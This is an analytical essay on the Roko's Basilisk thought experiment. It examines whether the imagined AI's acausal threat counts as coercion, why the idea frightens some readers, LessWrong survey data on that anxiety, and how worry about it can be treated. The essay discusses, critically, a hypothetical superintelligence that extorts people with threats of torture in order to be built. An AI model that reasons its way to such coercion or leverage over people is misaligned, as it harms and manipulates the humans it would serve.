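In 1969, the year he introduced other philosophers to Newcomb's problem, Robert Nozick also published an essay called "Coercion". His account, slightly simplified, is that one person coerces another into doing something only if all of the following are true.

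1. The first person threatens to bring about some consequence unless the second person does it.
2. The consequence would make not doing it much worse for the second person than it would otherwise have been.
3. The first person makes the threat in order to get the second person to do it, and wants the second person to realise this.
4. The second person does it.
5. The threat is part of their reason for doing it.

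Under the fourth condition, someone who refuses the Basilisk has not been coerced, however frightened they are, though something may have tried to coerce them.

Even that is doubtful, because the machine doesn't exist, has no intentions and has sent no message. A defender of the Basilisk argument could reply that a message isn't always necessary. In LessWrong's story of Alice and Bob, Alice can read Bob's program, so she knows his policy as well as if he had written her a letter. If Bob has that policy because it gets money out of people like her, it would be pedantic to deny that he is threatening her. But someone who has read about the Basilisk hasn't read the machine's program, only what other people think a machine might do.

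Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. An employer might say he will close the factory if his workers vote for a union. That is a threat if he would do it to punish them, but it may only be a warning if the union's wages would bankrupt him. Roko's post was a warning about somebody else's threat, since he couldn't carry out the punishment or call it off. The same is true of anyone who retells the story, though someone who told it to frighten others into donating would be manipulating them.

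A blackmailer normally says what she wants, but here the victim has to work it out. In Roko's version, the machine wants money, and in Auerbach's it wants a lifetime's devotion. In a passage by the journalist Tom Chivers, which West Coast Stat Views quotes, it wants people to work on it "as fast as possible". In Mitchell Porter's story of Egbert and the puppies, which RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes, a character called Tom knows about Egbert only because he imagined him. He takes the daydream seriously enough to buy the books that Egbert demands.

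### Threats, offers and baselines

In Chivers's version, the machine says that if you work to create it, it won't torture a copy of you. This is worded like an offer, as is a robber's promise not to shoot you if you hand over your wallet. Nozick compares a proposal with a baseline, whatever its wording. The baseline is what would have happened to you in the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes one of your options worse than the baseline, and an offer makes one of them better.

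Under the Basilisk's proposal, you lose c if you comply and D if you refuse. These losses are the same whatever the baseline, meaning what the machine would otherwise have done, but whether the proposal is a threat depends on that baseline.

| Without the proposal, the machine would | Baseline | Effect of the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave you alone | 0 | Refusing now leads to −D | Threat |
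| Punish you anyway | −D | Complying now leads to −c | Offer |

Roko's machine belongs in the first row. It is benevolent and would have no reason to hurt anybody if doing so couldn't get it more help.

The second row is harder to classify, because "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, then says he will skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary morning, but a threat if the baseline is how he ought to treat another person. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the victim would prefer, so the owner is making a threat. By that rule, a machine that tortured everybody except its helpers would also be making a threat.

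RationalWiki mentions a version in which the machine rewards donors as well as punishing everyone else. If it only gave donors extra luxury and left everyone else in a pleasant world, that would be an offer. If it shut everyone else out of a pleasant world that it could easily share, its proposal would be an offer or a threat depending on whether it owed them a place there.

Anyone who follows Yudkowsky's advice to accept acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail needs the baseline to tell the two apart. In Parfit's story, a driver will take you out of the desert if you agree to pay her $1,000. This is an offer if she owes you nothing, but a threat to neglect her duty if she is obliged to rescue a dying stranger. Somebody who refused everything that counted as a threat by moral standards might die in the desert.

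A more useful baseline here is what the other party would have done if they had been sure you would never give them what they wanted. The driver would have left you where you were, so paying her gets you something you would not otherwise have had. The blackmailer would have left you alone, so being willing to pay her only gives her a reason to write to you. You can therefore pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer without first deciding what either owes you.

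This baseline has drawbacks. If the slave owner beats the slave out of habit, refusing the proposal won't stop the beatings. Strategically, the slave might as well treat the proposal as an offer, even though the owner is wronging him. A threatener could also start hurting people, claim he would have done it anyway, and then charge them to stop. To see through this, his victims would need to know why he started.

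The Basilisk is an easier case because its proposal is a threat on either baseline. If Roko's machine had been sure that nobody would give in, it would have had no motive to punish people, and it ought not to punish them anyway. Someone who refuses threats but accepts trades can therefore refuse the proposal without giving up any worthwhile trades.

### Where the pressure comes from

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal coerces you only if it is wrongful and leaves you no acceptable alternative to giving in. The Basilisk feels coercive largely because it seems to leave no such alternative. Several features of the argument create this impression, and psychologists have studied similar pressures in other settings. None of their studies involved the Basilisk, so they can suggest why it frightens people but can't prove it.

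You can usually ignore a stranger's demand, but the Basilisk argument treats doing nothing as refusing, so just reading it seems to put you on one side or the other. This may be hardest on people who feel responsible for any harm they fail to prevent. Such feelings are common in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts recur and people feel driven to do things that relieve the distress. Salkovskis and colleagues (2000) compared people with OCD, people with other anxiety disorders and people with neither. Those with OCD agreed more strongly with statements about responsibility, such as the claim that failing to prevent a disaster is as bad as causing it.

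The argument also applies only to people who have heard it. In Annie Dillard's *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), a hunter asks a priest whether he would have gone to hell if he had not known about God and sin. The priest says no, and the hunter asks, "Then why did you tell me?" People who have read about the Basilisk can't unlearn it, but they can try not to think about it in detail, as Yudkowsky urged in 2010.

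Trying not to think about something can be difficult. In "Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression" (1987), Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. They were told to ring a bell whenever they thought of one, and they rang it repeatedly. When the researchers then asked them to think about the bear, they did so more than people who had been free to think about it from the start. In a second experiment, people given something specific to think about instead were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards.

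More recent work suggests that suppression doesn't always backfire. Mamat and Anderson (2023) trained 120 adults over three days to block out either thoughts of things they feared or neutral thoughts. The suppressed fears became less vivid and caused less anxiety, and they did not come back more strongly. So pushing the Basilisk out of mind doesn't necessarily make things worse for worried readers.

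Readers may have a reason to try not to think about the machine, because Roko's argument makes thinking about it seem dangerous. The belief that a thought can cause harm, which psychologists call thought-action fusion, is distressing even if the thought is harmless. Rassin and colleagues (1999) connected people to what looked like a device for recording brain activity and told them it could detect the word "apple" in their thoughts. They falsely told some of them that thinking the word could give another person an electric shock unless they quickly pressed a button. These people thought about apples more often than the others, tried harder not to, and felt more uncomfortable.

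Complying might not bring much relief either, since the machine's demand has no clear limit. Even a donor who gave everything might worry that they should have started earlier. This resembles scrupulosity, a form of OCD in which people fear that they have sinned or done something immoral. They may repeat a prayer many times because they can't be sure they said it properly.

Nelson and colleagues (2006) studied scrupulosity in 71 people with OCD. Those with more severe scrupulosity tended to believe more strongly that unwanted thoughts were important and had to be controlled. They also felt more responsible for preventing harm and were more likely to think that having a bad thought was as wrong as acting on it. The study doesn't show whether these beliefs cause scrupulosity or result from it. But someone who already held them would find much to worry about in the Basilisk argument, including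 a judge that might know their thoughts.

Finally, nobody can test the threat, negotiate with the machine or get confirmation that they have met its demands. An uneventful year is very little evidence against the threat, because you would expect one whether or not the machine will exist one day. With no experience to lower their estimate of the threat's probability, people may focus mainly on how terrible the punishment would be.

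The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency probability neglect. In "Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks" (2001), the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. These are the median answers.

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
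| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the outcome was 99 times as likely, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the loss but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee attributed the difference to the stronger feelings aroused by the shock. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) found that people also gave less weight to probability when the outcome was unemotional but not monetary, so fear may not be the whole explanation. In either case, someone who responds to the Basilisk in this way is reacting mostly to D and hardly at all to p.

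Vivid stories can have a similar effect. One LessWrong reader described being mildly disturbed by the account of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The reader had always thought hell was ludicrously unlikely, but it felt more probable after reading the novel, even though fiction is not evidence.

### The resemblance to religion

Many people have noticed that the Basilisk resembles a god who punishes unbelievers. RationalWiki suggests replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". A respondent quoted in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called the Basilisk a "Rational Devil", in contrast to a superintelligent "Rational Messiah", and found it "silly and mildly off-putting".

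Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and artificial intelligence, takes the resemblance more seriously in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. She considers how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and how people on LessWrong reacted to it. She argues that expecting a singularity that acts and has its own aims can be an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who may not think of themselves as religious. Singler finds this interesting because the communities she studied say they want to perfect human rationality and contrast this with religion, which they deride.

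Her interpretation might help explain why the argument affects people who would laugh at a sermon about hell. They may have stopped believing in God but still fear a judge who knows everything they have done. A machine could provoke that fear even in people who don't believe in anything supernatural.

An argument can resemble a religious one and still be sound, so critics who call the Basilisk a religion for programmers haven't refuted it. The resemblance also doesn't show that people who worry about the machine worship it or want to serve it. Believers usually think God deserves their obedience, whereas Roko thought nobody should build his machine.

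### How many people have worried about it

Roko's post mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had been worried enough to have nightmares, while Auerbach wrote in Slate that several LessWrong users had them. The difference may come from Yudkowsky's deletion notice, in which he wrote that the post had harmed "at least some readers", without mentioning nightmares or giving a number. A commenter on Bensinger's 2015 post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, had the impression that the person who had been most upset was prone to "a combination of anxiety and obsession", but did not say what that impression was based on.

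In the 2016 LessWrong survey, about one respondent in five reported having felt some anxiety about the Basilisk, though this includes people who felt it only for a moment. Another question covered the longest time respondents had spent worrying about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| Between a few seconds and an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| Between a day and a week | 80 | 5.3% |
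| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

The survey's organisers reported that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour. That figure seems to include people who had never worried. Without them it is about 88%, so most of the worry was still brief. The answers about worry are also hard to reconcile with those about anxiety, because 804 people reported some worry but only 331 reported any anxiety. Perhaps many of them counted a minute's thought about the problem as worry.

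When asked whether they were worried at the time, 29 people said yes, 60 said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,522 said no. Even in this self-selected group, 13 people had worried for a month or more, four of them for years.

Auerbach suggested that believing in the Basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about the Basilisk, but the increase was much larger for people with anxiety disorders, especially OCD. This fits the research on responsibility and scrupulosity, although the diagnoses were self-reported and some of the groups were small.

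### Anxiety, belief and compliance

Far fewer people believed the argument than had felt anxious about it. In the survey, 75 people (5.1%) said that the argument was correct, another 339 (23.1%) said that it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) said that it wasn't correct. The organisers suspected that some of the 75 were joking or careless, since a few per cent of people will agree with almost anything in a survey. Eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the Basilisk was.

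The survey provides less evidence about compliance. People who thought the argument was correct and people who had ever worried about the Basilisk were each about twice as likely as others to have given money to MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Fear may not explain this, because people who already worry about dangerous AI are more likely both to support MIRI and to take the Basilisk seriously. The size of the gifts also counts against fear as the motive. The most common donation among people who had worried about the Basilisk was $10, far less than the entire disposable income it is supposed to demand.

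Roko, who said he was following his own lottery plan, is the closest to a documented case of compliance. But he also wanted people to build a different machine, so even he was hardly doing what the popular version demands.

People can also respond to fear without complying. Some LessWrong users reportedly tried to hide from the Basilisk by looking for ways to erase evidence of themselves, but erasing it would have done nothing to help create the Basilisk.

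More recently, a LessWrong user argued in a long essay that this kind of extortion might work on humans. The user addressed the essay only to people who had already thought about the Basilisk so much that they were no longer sure ignoring it would protect them, and suggested that trying to forget the idea might now make things worse for them. The user also took the number of people who stayed frightened, despite many attempts to refute the argument, as a sign that a machine might have reason to threaten them.

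Feeling coerced is poor evidence that the threat is real, because people often stay frightened of things that can't hurt them. The participants who believed that thinking of apples could shock someone were also uncomfortable, but their discomfort was no evidence that the device worked.

The same user had asked LessWrong for a single clear reason not to worry. People suggested several, including that we know almost nothing about what future machines would want. The user objected to each, and thought that even a 1% chance of torture was too high to be complacent about. One person replied that the user's own brain was subjecting them to Pascal's mugging, and that it can be rational to fall back on common sense when an argument is strange and hard to evaluate. Another said that whether extortion works is partly a choice, because giving in to it creates the incentive for it.

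People can also fear that machines will punish them for trying to save the world, which is the opposite of Roko's threat. *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, a New York Times article (Beam, 2025), profiled Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had been part of the rationalist community around LessWrong. According to Beam, LaSota could not stop thinking about the Basilisk. LaSota wrote on her blog that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of unfriendly AIs would have her "tortured until the end of the universe".

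Roko's donors could escape punishment by helping, but LaSota would have had to give up to escape it. Her coalition is more like the rival machines that punish people for helping. The difference between the two demands shows how easily people can change the demand when no machine has made one.

Beam's article is mainly about a group of LaSota's associates whom prosecutors connect with several killings. Despite the headline, LaSota had not been charged with carrying out any of them when the article appeared in July 2025. Beam writes that revenge and mental health problems seemed to motivate the killings more than ideology did. Nothing in the article shows that the Basilisk led anyone to commit a crime, and LaSota's account of her fears isn't evidence that it did.

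### How the ban affected worried readers

When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, he said that the psychological damage to readers would be enough reason to remove it even if everything in it was false. This was reasonable, because a false idea can still keep someone awake at night, and a moderator who has seen that happen doesn't have to settle whether the argument is sound before acting.

But the same reasoning doesn't justify removing the replies, which might have helped. RationalWiki reports that moderators left pages full of "comment deleted" notices, and that people wrote contorted posts to discuss the subject without naming it. A frightened reader could see that others had discussed the Basilisk, but not why most of them had rejected it. The reader's only guidance was the site founder's view that the topic was too dangerous to discuss.

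The ban gave worried readers some evidence that the idea was dangerous, since people who know a subject well are usually better at judging its risks. It also removed many of their reasons to take the idea less seriously. Readers who were already trying to keep the thought out of their heads couldn't talk about it on the site where they had probably learned of it. Porter complained that LessWrong had hurriedly hidden the topic instead of discussing whether the threat was sensible or "just an illusion".

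Bensinger thought Yudkowsky's approach was a mistake whether or not Roko's argument could have been repaired. If it could, he should not have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public. If it couldn't, continuing the ban was an ineffective way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information. A commenter beneath his post partly defended censorship, arguing that people only hear about it when it fails, so it might usually work unnoticed. That may be true of quiet deletions, but this one was conspicuous from the start.

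Yudkowsky discussed the Basilisk openly on Reddit about two and a half years after he deleted the post. RationalWiki's editors complain that he kept calling his opponents' arguments flawed without explaining why. The reasons he kept to himself could do little to reassure anyone. The user who asked for a clear reason not to worry listed Yudkowsky's undisclosed reasons among the replies, and speculated that Yudkowsky might only have wanted to stop people from thinking about the subject.

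The editor who started RationalWiki's article on the Basilisk to help distressed readers later said he had received no more emails from them since. But the article also introduced the Basilisk to people who might never have heard of it. In the 2016 survey, 314 people said they had read the argument there, almost as many as the 323 who had read it in Roko's original post.

### What has helped

RationalWiki has a section for people worried about the basilisk, which says that others have worked through the idea and calmed down. It recommends spending time with people outside LessWrong and talking to them about other things. It also points out that decision theories are not binding on humans. If a theory seems to require you to give away everything you own because of an imaginary machine, you can conclude that something is wrong with the theory or with how you are using it.

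A good counterargument is enough to reassure some people. They may have encountered a version of the Basilisk that left out rival machines or never explained why the machine would bother to punish anyone. LessWrong now allows discussion of these points, as Raemon did in 2023.

Other people remain frightened even though they understand the objections or already think the idea is silly. RationalWiki's editors suggest that they talk to a therapist, and note that therapists, particularly on university campuses, are likely to have dealt with scrupulosity before. A person can get help with an anxiety they know is unreasonable without persuading the therapist that the Basilisk is plausible or explaining timeless decision theory.

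When a worry has become an obsession, looking for another refutation may keep it going. Each answer brings relief until the person thinks of an exception and has to look for another answer. In exposure and response prevention, an established treatment for OCD, people work with a therapist to deliberately face the thought they fear without the checking, rituals or requests for reassurance they normally use to relieve the fear.

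Edna Foa and colleagues (2005) tested this treatment in a trial with 122 adults who had OCD. After twelve weeks, 62% of those assigned to it had improved substantially, compared with 8% of those assigned to a placebo pill. Nobody has run a similar trial with people who fear the Basilisk, and many of them don't have OCD. But the treatment teaches patients to leave a small doubt unresolved and get on with other things, so it doesn't depend on proving that the feared event is impossible.
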